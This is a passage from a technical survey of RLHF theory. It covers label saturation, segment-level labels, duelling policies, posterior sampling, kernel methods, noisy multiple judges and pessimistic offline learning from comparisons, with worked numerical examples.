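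Unlike Chatterji and colleagues, Elahi and colleagues optimise a policy against the fitted reward in their grid experiment. On an 8-by-8 grid with H = 50, the agent has to collect three coins and reach a goal while avoiding a dangerous cell, and each move has a 9 per cent chance of going astray. Seven features describe an episode, including the final distance to the goal and whether the agent picked up each coin. The agent updates its reward estimate after each labelled episode and improves its policy by a policy gradient on simulated episodes. They report that it learned an optimal policy with both four and six score levels, in 20 runs of 6,000 episodes each. Learning slowed when they replaced a share of the scores with random ones. Apart from this added noise, the scores came from a simulated judge who follows the softmax model exactly, so the tests don't show how well the method works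 with a person whose scores follow a different pattern.

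## Labels on segments of an episode

A judge can also give the agent more information by labelling parts of an episode separately. Du and colleagues divide an episode of H steps into m segments of equal length and ask for a good-or-bad label on each. In their driving example, annotators give a thumbs up or down to separate stretches of a drive, such as crossing an intersection, reversing or parking. The judge labels the whole episode when m = 1 and each step when m = H.

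The likelihood has the same form as before. The i-th segment, τ_i, is labelled good with probability σ(θ·φ(τ_i)), where φ counts visits to each state-action pair and θ lists the pairs' rewards, each between −r_max and r_max. With m segments per episode, N episodes give Nm labels, and the agent fits θ to all of them at once.

### Saturation

Suppose H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, so a perfect episode has a total reward of 50. A judge who labels whole episodes gives this one a bad label with probability 2 × 10⁻²², and an episode with a total of 25 a bad label with probability 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. The agent will never see a bad label for either, so it can't learn which is better. If the judge instead labels 20 segments of five steps, the segment totals are 2.5 and 1.25. The perfect episode then gets 1.5 bad labels on average and the other gets 4.5, so a few episodes are enough to tell them apart.

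This effect is *saturation*: where totals are large, σ is nearly flat, and good and better behaviour earn the same labels. For segments, the curvature constant is

κ = exp(H·r_max/m) + exp(−H·r_max/m) + 2.

The error of the fitted scores grows with √κ, which is roughly exp(H·r_max/(2m)). Dividing the episode into more segments (a larger m) shrinks the exponent. Du and colleagues prove a regret bound that contains the factor √κ.

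| Segments m | Steps in each | Largest segment total | exp(H·r_max/(2m)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 148 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Most of the gain comes early, since going from 20 segments to 100 requires five times as many labels but lowers the factor only from 3.5 to 1.3.

All of this assumes that the judge applies the same θ and the same threshold of 0 to segments of any length. A drive made of slightly good moments then counts as overwhelmingly good if it lasts long enough. A person might instead judge the average quality of what they saw, in which case long episodes would not saturate the labels and cutting them up would help much less.

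### Planning with a randomly drawn reward

The algorithm of Du and colleagues, SegBiTS, assumes that the agent knows the transitions. It repeats four steps:

1. Fit θ̂ to all segment labels so far by penalised maximum likelihood, with penalty strength λ.
2. Compute the design matrix Σ = κλI + Σ φ(τ_i)φ(τ_i)ᵀ, summed over all past segments, and draw a noise vector ξ from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance κν²Σ⁻¹.
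3. Find the best policy for the reward θ̂ + ξ with an ordinary planner.
4. Play one episode with that policy and collect its m labels.

This is *posterior sampling*. The inverse of the design matrix makes the noise small in directions with a lot of data and large in directions with little. In the two-action example with M = diag(42, 2), the agent has played AA ten times and BB never. If the scale of the noise is 1, its standard deviation is 0.15 for the reward of A and 0.71 for the reward of B. If the fitted total reward is 2.2 for AA and 0 for BB, then BB has the higher total under the drawn reward about 6 per cent of the time, and the agent tries it. If the agent played BB ten times and the fit did not change, this chance would fall below one in a million.

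The factor ν comes from the error bound for the fit. It makes the noise in any policy's total as wide as the possible error in that total, so in every episode the drawn reward has at least a 12 per cent chance of giving the best policy its true value or more. Being optimistic this often is enough for the same kind of regret proof as with exploration bonuses.

Du and colleagues can use an ordinary planner because they judge a policy by its expected total reward, which is a sum over steps, rather than by the chance of a good label. The best action in a state then doesn't depend on the reward collected so far in the episode, so the planner doesn't need the running totals that Chatterji and colleagues had to track. An ordinary planner also works with posterior sampling, since the perturbed reward is still one number for each state and action.

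The algorithm is less practical in other respects, because the proof requires a very large noise scale ν. With nine states, five actions, H = 100 and a label on every step, after 30,000 episodes the noise would still be dozens of times larger than any true reward, so a usable version needs a much smaller ν.

Du and colleagues simulate an environment of that size, with r_max = 0.5 and 30,000 episodes, and average the results over 20 runs. After the first step, every state is either good, with reward 0.5, or bad, with reward −0.5. One of the five actions leads to a good state 90 per cent of the time, and each of the other four does so 10 per cent of the time. A random agent collects a total reward of about −24 per episode, so with m = 1 it almost never sees a good label and has nothing to learn from. With m = 20, about 27 per cent of its labels are good, compared with 86 per cent for the best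 policy. Regret fell rapidly as m increased from 1 to 100, most steeply between 1 and 20. The same happened when the agent also had to learn the transitions.

### Why no algorithm avoids the factor

A better algorithm can't remove the exponential factor from the worst case. To prove this, Du and colleagues construct an environment in which the first action decides the whole episode. The right action leads to a reward of r_max at every step, and any other action to (1 − ε)r_max, with a small ε. Writing x = H·r_max/m, the segment totals are x and (1 − ε)x. The chances of a good label differ by about σ′(x)·εx, and the variance of a label is σ′(x). One label therefore carries information of about

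(σ′(x)·εx)² / σ′(x) = σ′(x)·ε²x²

on which of the two the agent is looking at. Reliable identification takes a total of about 1. Now choose ε so that the Nm labels from N episodes fall just short, which means ε ≈ 1/(x√(Nm·σ′(x))). The agent will be wrong in a fixed share of its episodes, and each mistake costs ε·H·r_max = εmx. Multiplying by N gives a regret of about

√(Nm/σ′(x)) ≈ √(Nm) · exp(H·r_max/(2m)).

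This bound gains a factor of √(|S||A|) when there are many starting states and actions to learn separately. The exponent in the theorem is smaller than in the upper bound by an arbitrarily small fraction. For linear rewards with d features, Liu and colleagues removed that gap and proved a lower bound of order d·√(Nm)·exp(H·r_max/(2m)), for r_max of at least ½. Both results hold only once N exceeds a multiple of exp(H·r_max/m), which is more than 10²¹ episodes for m = 1 in the example with H = 100. With fewer episodes, the agent fails to detect even a large ε in these environments and keeps losing a fixed share of the reward.

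The lower bounds also contain √m, so cutting an episode very finely eventually raises them. In the hard environment, the better behaviour gains the same small advantage at every step. These advantages add up over a longer segment, while the standard deviation of a label never exceeds one half. With H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, the product √m · exp(H·r_max/(2m)) is 15.6 at m = 20, 11.7 at m = 50 and 12.8 at m = 100. Further cuts stop helping at roughly two to five steps per segment, at least in this environment.

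These environments are hard because all actions share a large reward. This reward pushes every total into the flat part of σ, although the agent needs only the small differences between totals. A stricter judge, with a threshold near the usual total, would bring the labels back to the steep part.

### When each segment has a numerical total

If the judge reports the total reward of each segment, the number of segments hardly matters for choosing a policy. Suppose every step adds independent noise with variance 1 to the reward. The noise in a single total for 100 steps then has a standard deviation of 10. With twenty segments of five steps, the noise in each total has a standard deviation of only 2.2, but the noise in their sum still has a standard deviation of 10. Shorter segments do show more precisely where in the episode the reward came from. However, the agent chooses a policy by its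 value over a whole episode, and in the worst case shorter segments don't improve the estimate of that value.

The bounds agree with this calculation. Du and colleagues prove a leading regret term of order |S||A|√(HN) for their algorithm E-LinUCB and a lower bound of order √(|S||A|HN), and neither depends on m except through logarithms. With d features, Liu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match at d√(HN). E-LinUCB first explores with a mix of policies chosen to maximise the data in the direction that has the least. It then plans with an optimistic bonus, which takes a lot of computation.

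Du and colleagues tested E-LinUCB for 1,000 episodes on a problem with three states and five actions, and regret barely changed with m. This is weak evidence, because the published formula sets the initial exploration phase to at least 1,500 episodes here, so the algorithm as written would have only explored. Liu and colleagues provide a better test, using a posterior-sampling algorithm with no such phase. Its regret also varied only mildly with m over 20,000 episodes with 30 states and six actions.

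### Unknown transitions and uneven segments

An agent that has to learn the transitions faces two kinds of uncertainty that are hard to combine, because its knowledge of transitions concerns single steps and its knowledge of rewards concerns whole segments. For small environments, Du and colleagues add a transition bonus to the sampled reward of each state and action, then plan with the estimated transitions.

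Liu and colleagues study large environments in which d known features of a state and an action determine both the reward and the transition probabilities. In every episode, their agent draws many reward vectors instead of one. It computes a plan for each vector, adding a bonus at every step for uncertain transitions, and follows the plan with the highest predicted value. Each draw has at least a 12 per cent chance of being optimistic about the best policy, so at least one draw is nearly certain to be optimistic if the number of draws grows with ln N. For 20,000 episodes and an error probability of 0.1, the formula gives 116 draws per episode. Learning the transitions adds a term of order d²H²√N(ν/√λ + r_max) to the regret bound. This term has no separate exponential factor, so more segments still help as long as learning the reward is the harder part.

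The simulations for binary labels used the same 30 states, with H = 24 and r_max = 0.1, so the largest possible total reward is only 2.4. The exponential factor falls from 3.3 at m = 1 to 1.05 at m = 24. Regret still fell substantially as m increased, with both known and unknown transitions.

Liu and colleagues also let the agent choose the cuts after it has seen the trajectory but before the judge labels it. A segment of length ℓ then contributes 1/σ′(ℓ·r_max), roughly exp(ℓ·r_max), to a sum under the square root of the regret bound. This function is convex, so for a given number of segments the sum is smallest when all have the same length. One long segment can dominate the sum. With H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, twenty segments of five steps give a sum of 285, while one segment of 24 steps and nineteen of four give about 163,000, which makes the square root 24 times as large.

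In simulations with four and six segments, equal lengths gave the lowest regret, and regret generally rose as the cuts became more uneven. It is still unknown whether well-chosen uneven cuts could do better. The analysis assumes that every step might earn the full r_max, so it can't show any benefit from placing a long segment over a stretch where little happens. The simulations don't settle the question either, because they used the same cuts in every episode and a reward that depended only on the action, so no part of the trajectory was inherently less eventful.

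### Choosing what to compare

Preference labels are another way to avoid saturation, because any reward that two trajectories share cancels in the comparison. The labels saturate only if one trajectory is far better than the other, and an agent can avoid such pairs by choosing which trajectories to compare. The results so far treat a language model's whole response as a single action.

A weak fixed opponent is a poor choice for comparisons. Li and Yan (2025) give an example in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* with three responses whose rewards are r_max, r_max − 2 and 0. If r_max = 10, the first two beat the third in 99.995 and 99.97 per cent of comparisons, so labels against it hardly separate them. The first would beat the second in 88 per cent of direct comparisons. Li and Yan prove that an optimistic agent that always compares its own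 response with one from such a weak reference policy can keep losing value for a number of rounds exponential in r_max.

Drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail. In a second example, the agent happens not to try the best response early on, and its optimism favours the other two. Comparisons between those two contain no information about the best one, so the agent may again need exponentially many rounds to find it.

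To fix this, Li and Yan compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the response used for comparison improves as the policy does. Their regret grows as N^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and depends polynomially on all other quantities. For β = 0 this is √N, and for β = 1 it is N^(2/3). They conjecture that some slowdown of this kind is unavoidable if the exponential factor is to be removed. The proof covers only a finite list of responses with no prompt, and for β > 0 it requires that the reference policy not disagree too much with the judge's preferences.

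*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent in stages against increasingly strong opponents. In each stage the opponent is fixed, and the agent learns to beat it as often as the best policy would. If the opponent is much worse than the best policy, the best policy wins almost every time. An agent with a similar win rate must therefore be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount, and it becomes the opponent in the next stage. After about R_max stages, where R_max is the range of possible rewards, the opponent is good enough that differences in win rate reflect differences in reward. As long as the agent's response has a reward at most 1 higher than the opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win probability.

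The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy is then of order d·R_max⁷/ε², up to logarithms. The seventh power is itself large, and it drops below exp(R_max) only from about R_max = 22. Several assumptions stand behind the bound:

- The judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the agent's set of candidate rewards includes the true one.
- The preference probabilities are linear in d known features, although Chen and colleagues also extend the result beyond this case.
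- The best policy is not too far from the reference policy.
- The judge is available throughout training to label new pairs.

Comparing models against a weak opponent can hide differences between them. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of an eight-billion-parameter language model, one on pairs drawn entirely from the current model and the other on pairs drawn half from the original model. After the second round, both versions beat the original model in 87 per cent of comparisons, but their average rewards, as scored by the judge model, were −3.35 and −4.09.

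Exploration bonuses can bring the factor back. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also measures regret in win probability, but adds a bonus for pairs whose feature difference is rare in the data. The theoretical width of that bonus contains 1/σ′(S), where S is the largest allowed length of θ, so it grows exponentially with S. The language-model version replaces this width with a constant divided by the typical uncertainty of past comparisons.

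Labels can also compare single actions instead of longer stretches of an episode. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the judge sees one state and two possible actions, and prefers an action according to its *advantage*, which is the value lost by taking that action and playing perfectly afterwards, written as a negative number. The scores then depend on how much a single choice matters rather than on the total reward of a long episode. However, the judge has to know how well a perfect player would do after each action. Someone who can tell whether clothes are folded may not know which of two arm movements gives a perfect robot the better chance of folding them. The advantages also have to be linear in known features.

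## Choosing between two trajectories in each episode

Li and Yan's agent compares single responses, which it can choose directly. An agent whose episodes have many steps and some randomness can't choose trajectories directly, so in each round it picks two policies and runs each once from the same starting state. The judge then marks the better trajectory. Each round therefore takes two episodes and yields one preference label.

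Regret has to cover both policies. Write V(π) for the expected total reward of policy π and V* for the value of the best policy. The *pairwise regret* over N rounds is

Σ ( V* − ½[V(π_t) + V(π′_t)] ),

where π_t and π′_t are the two policies in round t. The definition comes from duelling bandits, the one-step version of the problem. In the two-action example, with θ_A = ln 3 and θ_B = −ln 3, AA has a total reward of 2.20 and AB a total of 0. A round that compares them costs 1.10, even though one of the two is the best possible episode. A round that compares AA with itself costs nothing, but its label is a coin toss. The agent has to accept some loss for as long as it wants to learn.

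### The two plausible policies that differ most

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, gave one of the first regret guarantees for this problem. Their agent fits θ by penalised maximum likelihood to the differences φ(τ) − φ(τ′) and builds a confidence set around the estimate. It then discards policies that are almost certainly worse than some other policy. Let φ(π) be the average feature vector of policy π. As before, u(v) = √(vᵀM⁻¹v) measures the uncertainty in direction v, with M now built from the differences between the policies compared so far. A policy π is plausible if, for every other policy π′,

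θ̂·(φ(π) − φ(π′)) + γ·u(φ(π) − φ(π′)) ≥ 0,

which means that no rival leads π by more than the margin of error γ·u. From the plausible policies, the agent runs the pair with the largest u(φ(π) − φ(π′)), the pair whose comparison is most uncertain.

This rule keeps regret low. If the confidence set contains the true θ, the best policy π* is plausible, as is π_t, so π* beats π_t by at most γ·u(φ(π*) − φ(π_t)) under the estimate and by at most twice that under the true θ. The agent could have run the pair (π*, π_t), so that pair can't be more uncertain than the one it chose. Each of the two chosen policies therefore falls short of π* by at most 2γ·u(φ(π_t) − φ(π′_t)), and the sum of these terms grows like √N.

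In the two-action example, suppose that M starts as 2I, that γ = 20 and that the fit stays at the true weights. The agent first compares the two extremes, AA and BB, for 21 rounds, and each round adds 2.20 to its regret. The margin of error then falls below the lead of AA over every other policy at once, because all the differences lie along (1, −1). From then on the agent plays AA in both episodes, so its total regret is about 46. The γ in the theorem is much larger because it contains a multiple of κ, which is 83 for a difference as large as that between AA and BB.

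For fixed bounds on the features and weights, the regret bound is of order κd√N if the agent knows the transitions, where d is the number of features. The numbers of states and actions don't appear in it. An agent that must also learn the transitions estimates them from counts and adds bonuses, as Chatterji and colleagues do. This adds two terms to the bound, one of order H²√(|S||A|dN) and one of order H^(3/2)|S|√(|A|dN).

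The obstacle is finding the pair of policies. With 10 states, 4 actions and H = 10, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, policies that depend only on the state and the step. Pacchiano and colleagues also allow policies that depend on earlier states and actions, because their features need not be sums over steps. Even when the features are additive, ordinary planners can't maximise u. Efroni and colleagues faced the same difficulty with numerical labels.

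### Noise instead of a search

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, avoid the search by posterior sampling, which works with an ordinary planner, as in the algorithm of Du and colleagues. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features. The agent adds noise to the learned reward, with covariance proportional to M⁻¹, where M is now computed from the differences between labelled trajectories. It estimates future value by least squares and adds noise to that estimate too. For very unfamiliar states and actions, it assumes the largest reward that the remaining steps could bring.

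The second policy in each round is the first policy of the previous round. Over N rounds the second policies are the first ones shifted by one, so they lose about the same amount in total. (Wu and Sun add the two losses instead of averaging them, which doubles the regret.) This choice is also needed for the proof of optimism. Preference labels fix only differences in reward, so the agent can't be optimistic about the value of one policy alone. It has to be optimistic about the difference in value between the best policy and the comparison policy. The previous policy doesn't depend on the current noise, so the noise in that difference is normally distributed and has a constant chance of being large enough. Two runs of the current policy would not have this property, and they would also become more alike as the policy settled.

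The agent also decides whether each pair is worth a label. It considers two independent draws θ₀ and θ₁ and asks the judge only if the average of

|(φ(τ) − φ(τ′))·(θ₀ − θ₁)|

exceeds a threshold ε. For normal noise of scale s, this average is 1.13·s·u(φ(τ) − φ(τ′)), so the rule is a threshold on the same measure of uncertainty as before.

A higher threshold reduces the number of labels but increases regret. If ε = N^(−b), with b between 0 and ½, regret grows as N^(1−b) and the number of labels as N^(2b). Ignoring other factors, over a million rounds b = ½ gives a regret of 1,000 with a million labels, and b = ¼ gives a regret of about 32,000 with 1,000 labels. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues showing that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off between the exponents.

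The other factors are large. With B as the bound on the length of θ, the regret bound is of order

ε√d·N + d³H^(5/2)√(κ+B²)·√N + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)(κ+B²)^(3/2).

For d = 20 and H = 10, the last term alone exceeds 10¹⁶. No agent can lose more than 2H per round, so the bound is informative only after more than 10¹⁵ rounds. Wu and Sun showed that an agent can achieve √N regret while planning in polynomial time, but the constants in their bound can't be used to estimate how many comparisons a real task needs.

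### PROSTO: kernels instead of features

A linear model needs a designer who knows the right features. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) replaces the features with a *kernel*, a function k(z, z′) that measures the similarity of two state-action pairs z and z′. The reward and the transition probabilities can then be any functions smooth enough for the kernel. A kernel is equivalent to a feature vector φ(z), usually infinitely long, with φ(z)·φ(z′) = k(z, z′), and the algorithm needs only these products.

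Their algorithm, PROSTO, repeats five steps:

1. It fits θ to all past labels by penalised logistic regression. The input for each past round is the trajectory difference, Σ φ(z_h) − Σ φ(z′_h). Although θ has infinitely many entries, the best fit is a weighted sum of the past differences, so after t rounds there are only t numbers to find.
2. It draws two independent noise functions, one for each policy, from a *Gaussian process*. This is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly normal. The covariance of the noise at z₁ and z₂ is β²φ(z₁)ᵀM⁻¹φ(z₂), where β is the width of the confidence set and M is the penalised design matrix of the trajectory differences.
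3. Working backwards from the last step, it estimates the value of the next state from the current state and action. This is a separate regression, by penalised least squares on the observed transitions, with a fixed bonus for unfamiliar pairs.
4. It adds up the fitted reward, the noise, the estimated future value and the transition bonus, and limits the sum to a range around zero. Each policy takes the action with the highest sum under its own noise function.
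5. It runs both policies from the same start and stores the label and the transitions.

The two regressions are separate because the agent observes a transition at every step but gets only one label for each pair of episodes.

The noise must be correlated across state-action pairs in the right way. Suppose the agent in the two-action example has compared AA with BB ten times, M started as 2I, and β = 1. The noise in the total for AA then has a standard deviation of 1.0, but the noise in the difference between AA and BB has a standard deviation of only 0.31. Most of the noise raises or lowers A and B together. The labels can't rule out such a shift, and it doesn't affect the plan.

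A fixed bonus for reward uncertainty would have to be β·u(φ(τ) − φ(τ′)), which depends on both complete trajectories. The agent can't calculate it when choosing an action, because chance has not yet determined the rest of either trajectory. Separate bonuses for each step don't solve this, because steps can reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose the first step contributes +1 in an unexplored direction, and the agent can choose +1 or −1 in the same direction at the second. The trajectory's component in that direction is then 2 or 0, and a trajectory with 0 is uninformative about that direction. Per-step bonuses rate the two choices equally because they depend only on the size of each contribution. A noise function gives each step a signed number, and these numbers add up to 2 or 0 times the noise in that direction. The transition bonus in step 3 can be fixed because uncertainty about a transition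 concerns a single step.

In any round, the noise has a chance of nearly 16 per cent of making the first policy's plan optimistic enough about the best policy's lead over the second. This is enough for a regret proof, as in the linear case, but the rate is slower. It depends on the kernel's eigenvalues, which show how quickly the contribution of finer and finer detail dies away. If the j-th eigenvalue shrinks as j^(−p), with p > 1, regret grows as N raised to the power

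1 − (p − 1)² / (2p(p + 1)).

For p = 3 this is 1 − 4/24 ≈ 0.83. The common Matérn kernels have p = 1 + 2ν/D, where ν is the smoothness of the kernel and D is the dimension of a state-action pair, so p = 3 when ν = D.

| Decay p | Regret exponent | Factor by which N must grow to cut average regret to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 10¹² |
| 3 | 0.83 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 0.73 | 5,600 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 520 |

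With √N regret, the factor would be 100. Learning is slower because the error bound for future values must hold for every value function the agent might compute, and a kernel allows very many such functions. The noise makes this worse, since its draws are rougher than any function in the kernel's class. Pavlovic and colleagues prove that each draw nonetheless lies close to a function in that class. They also let both penalties grow with N (as √N for p = 3), which smooths the estimates and limits the number of possible value functions. The bound still contains κ.

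Pavlovic and colleagues ran PROSTO five times on small problems with two-dimensional states, one-dimensional actions and standard test functions as rewards. Average regret fell over the rounds. The logarithm of regret also stayed below a straight line with the theoretical slope, but this is weak evidence about the growth rate because they set the unknown constant in the bound to 1. The computation required is polynomial in N but enormous. For a three-dimensional problem with a smooth kernel, their analysis places the noise function on a grid of order N⁶ points, or 10¹² after 100 rounds, so the simulation presumably used a much coarser grid.

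Neural networks allow an approximation that takes less computation. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train several copies of a reward model, an environment model and a value model, and use disagreement between the copies to measure uncertainty. Their planner simulates sequences of actions and scores each by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty at every step. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. Per-step bonuses don't account for the cancellation between steps, but on simulated robot-arm tasks the agent learned from fewer interactions, on average, than model-free methods and a model-based agent without the bonuses. The labels came from the tasks' true reward functions.

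### Turning preferences back into rewards

All these algorithms are designed specifically for preferences. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) show in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can often replace them when combined with an interface that converts preferences into rewards.

The interface keeps one fixed trajectory τ₀ from a random policy and a confidence set of reward functions. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface checks how much r(τ) − r(τ₀) varies across the set. If it varies little, the interface returns the value from any function in the set. Otherwise, the judge compares τ with τ₀ many times, and the interface inverts σ to estimate the difference from the win rate. For example, if τ wins 88 comparisons out of 100, its estimated reward is ln(88/12) ≈ 2.0 above that of τ₀. The result also shrinks the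 confidence set, so the interface uses the judge less often for later requests.

If the algorithm tolerates small errors in its rewards, it finds a nearly optimal policy in as many episodes as it would need with true rewards. The only extra requirement is labels, whose number is of order d²κ²/g², where g is the tolerated error and d measures the complexity of the reward class (roughly the number of features, for linear rewards). For a small environment in which the judge compares single state-action pairs, Wang and colleagues obtain bounds of order H³|S||A|/ε² episodes and H²|S|²|A|²κ²/ε² comparisons, where ε is the acceptable loss in value. With 10 states, 4 actions, H = 10 and reward differences of at most 1, the bounds are about 40,000/ε² episodes and 4 million/ε² comparisons, or about a hundred comparisons per episode.

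The bound is much worse if the judge compares whole trajectories, since κ² is then about 5 × 10⁸ for H = 10. The fixed τ₀ is also the kind of weak opponent that Li and Yan warn against. The underlying algorithm must be able to learn from one total per episode, as Efroni and colleagues' algorithm does. Repeating comparisons is also a practical problem, because a person who sees the same pair a hundred times will probably give the same answer each time, and a hundred different people may not share one θ.

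The interface also needs σ. Suppose a middle outcome beats the worst one in 73 per cent of comparisons, the best beats the middle in 88 per cent, and the best beats the worst in 95 per cent. Under the logistic function, the three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Another increasing function, flatter for large differences, fits the same percentages with rewards of 0, 1 and 5. Suppose the agent can either take the middle outcome for certain or gamble on a one in four chance of the best, otherwise getting the worst. The middle outcome is worth 1 under both sets of rewards, but the gamble is worth 0.75 under the first and 1.25 under the second. The better choice therefore depends on σ, and no number of labels on these outcomes can show which choice is better. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen even if σ is known to be one of two functions. The problem doesn't arise when the agent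 receives a reward after every step.

Some judges' preferences don't fit any reward function, for instance if they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For such judges, Wang and colleagues look for a policy, possibly a random mixture, that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. They treat this as a two-player game in which each player tries to produce the preferred trajectory, and solve it with existing methods for games.

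### Several imperfect judges

Using several judges gives more labels per comparison, but the judges may be wrong in ways that averaging doesn't remove. Shi and colleagues study J sources, such as annotators or automatic graders, that all label the same pair in every round. One trajectory comes from the agent's policy and the other from a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the agent's trajectory with probability p_t, and source j prefers it with probability p_t^j. The *deviation budget* ω limits the total error of each source:

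Σ_t |p_t^j − p_t| ≤ ω.

Regret here is the loss in the ideal judge's probability of preferring the agent's trajectory to the reference.

If the agent knows the transitions and the reward is linear in d features, regret is at most of order d√(N/J) + dω. No algorithm can guarantee less than the order of max{√(N/J), ω}, so the two bounds match in N, J and ω. The first term shrinks with more sources because averaging reduces random error. The second does not, because the sources can all err in the same way. For example, one action might beat the reference with probability ½ + ω/N and another with probability ½, while every source picks the winner by coin toss. Each source is then off by at most ω/N per round, which the budget allows, and the labels contain no information about which action is better. An agent that chooses wrongly half the time loses about ω/2 in total, however many sources it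 has. If the sources' errors were unrelated, averaging could cancel some of them, but the budget alone doesn't guarantee that.

The budget is strict, because with N = 10,000 rounds and J = 25 sources, √(N/J) is 20, and ω reaches 20 if a source is off by only 0.2 percentage points in an average round. If a source has a constant bias, its ω grows in proportion to N, and the bound no longer implies that average regret tends to zero. The guarantee is therefore not useful for judges who permanently disagree, like the two in Bradley and Terry's pork tasting.

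Ignoring the errors can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an optimistic agent that pools all labels as if they were correct has regret of order ω√N. For ω = 10 and N = 10,000 this is 1,000, while √(N/J) + ω is 30. Wrong labels do the most damage in directions where the agent has little data, and a confidence set that allows only for random error can then exclude the true reward. Shi and colleagues limit this damage by replacing maximum likelihood with weighted least squares, which gives less weight to a comparison if the agent was very uncertain about that pair at the time.

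If the agent must also learn the transitions, the regret bound gains a term of order √N that more sources don't reduce, because a trajectory gives only one observation of each of its transitions, even if 25 sources judge it. The agent also needs an upper bound on ω in advance, and the guarantee can fail if ω exceeds that bound. Shi and colleagues assume a planning routine that finds the most promising of all policies with memory, so their method requires the same kind of search as the method of Pacchiano and colleagues.

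## Learning from a fixed set of compared trajectories

The agents described so far could run new episodes and ask for new labels. In many applications the comparisons already exist, and collecting more is too slow or too expensive. The agent then has to choose a policy using a fixed set of N comparisons, a setting called *offline* learning. It can't test an option it is unsure about, so it needs a rule for choosing a policy despite that uncertainty.

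*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) starts with single-step episodes, in which a judge compares two actions in the same state, such as two responses to one prompt. The reward is linear in d known features, with weights θ. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true θ as the number of comparisons N grows, but that a policy optimised against that estimate can remain bad however large N is.

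### An estimate that converges and a plan that fails

Suppose there is one state with three actions, A, B and C. A beat B in 600 of 1,000 comparisons. The judge compared C only once, with A, and preferred C. Rewards are measured relative to A, so A has reward 0 and θ = (θ_B, θ_C).

The best fit for B is θ_B = −ln(600/400) ≈ −0.41. C has never lost a comparison, so its fitted reward is finite only because Zhu and colleagues limit the length of θ. With a limit of 2, the fit gives θ_C ≈ 1.96, which means an 88 per cent chance that C beats A. C has the highest fitted reward, so the planner picks it based on a single label.

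If the true reward of C is −1, C wins its only comparison 27 per cent of the time, and the planner then chooses C and loses 1. The expected loss is 0.27, and a million more comparisons between A and B would not reduce it. The problem gets worse with more such actions. If twenty actions are each worth 1 less than A and each is compared with A once, the chance that at least one of them wins is 99.8 per cent, and a planner that maximises the fitted reward will then choose one that won by chance.

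The convergence result is still true, because it measures the error only on the pairs that the judge compared. Let x_i be the feature difference in the i-th comparison. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√( (1/N) Σ [(θ̂ − θ)·x_i]² ) ≤ c·κ·√((d + ln(1/δ))/N),

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. (The published statement computes κ from half the possible range of scores, but the proof uses the full range.) In the example, the fitted reward for C is off by 2.96, but this error enters only one of the 1,001 terms, so the left-hand side is about 0.09. With 100,000 comparisons between A and B it would be 0.009, although the fitted reward for C would be just as wrong.

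Zhu and colleagues prove the failure with an example of four actions, whose features are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The true weights are −1 and 0.1, so the fourth action is the best, with a reward of 0.1. The judge compares the first two actions N − 1 times, and the second with the third once. The second action wins that single comparison in 27 per cent of data sets, although its true reward is 1 lower than the third's. The fit then gives the first feature a positive weight, and the planner picks one of the two worst actions. The average loss is at least 0.1 for every N above 1. In simulations, as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 500, the error of the estimate fell as expected, but the policy did not improve.

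### Planning for the worst case

The remedy is pessimism. The agent builds the same kind of confidence set as the optimistic agents, an ellipsoid of radius ℓ around θ̂, with M = Σ x_i x_iᵀ. It then scores each policy π by the lowest value that any θ in the set gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. With v as a reference vector, the score is

θ̂·(φ(π) − v) − ℓ·u(φ(π) − v),

where φ(π) is the average feature vector of π and u the same measure of uncertainty as before. Optimism would add the last term, and pessimism subtracts it.

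In the example, A has features (0, 0), B has (1, 0) and C has (0, 1), so the diagonal entries of M are 1,000 and 1. The table uses A as the reference and sets the radius ℓ to 5 for illustration, because the formula for ℓ contains an unspecified constant.

| Action | Fitted reward | Uncertainty u | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.41 | 0.03 | −0.56 |
| C | 1.96 | 1 | −3.04 |

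The agent now picks A, and any radius above 1.96 is enough to reject C. Enforcing the length limit inside the set too would limit the worst case for C to about −2, and the agent would still pick A. More comparisons could lead the agent to choose C. After 100 comparisons with A, u would be 0.1, and the agent would choose C only if C had won more than 62 of them.

The reference vector is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has the feature difference (0, 1), so the data contain no information about how the first feature affects reward, and the worst-case reward of either action on its own can be arbitrarily low. The uncertainty is small when one action's reward is measured relative to the other's.

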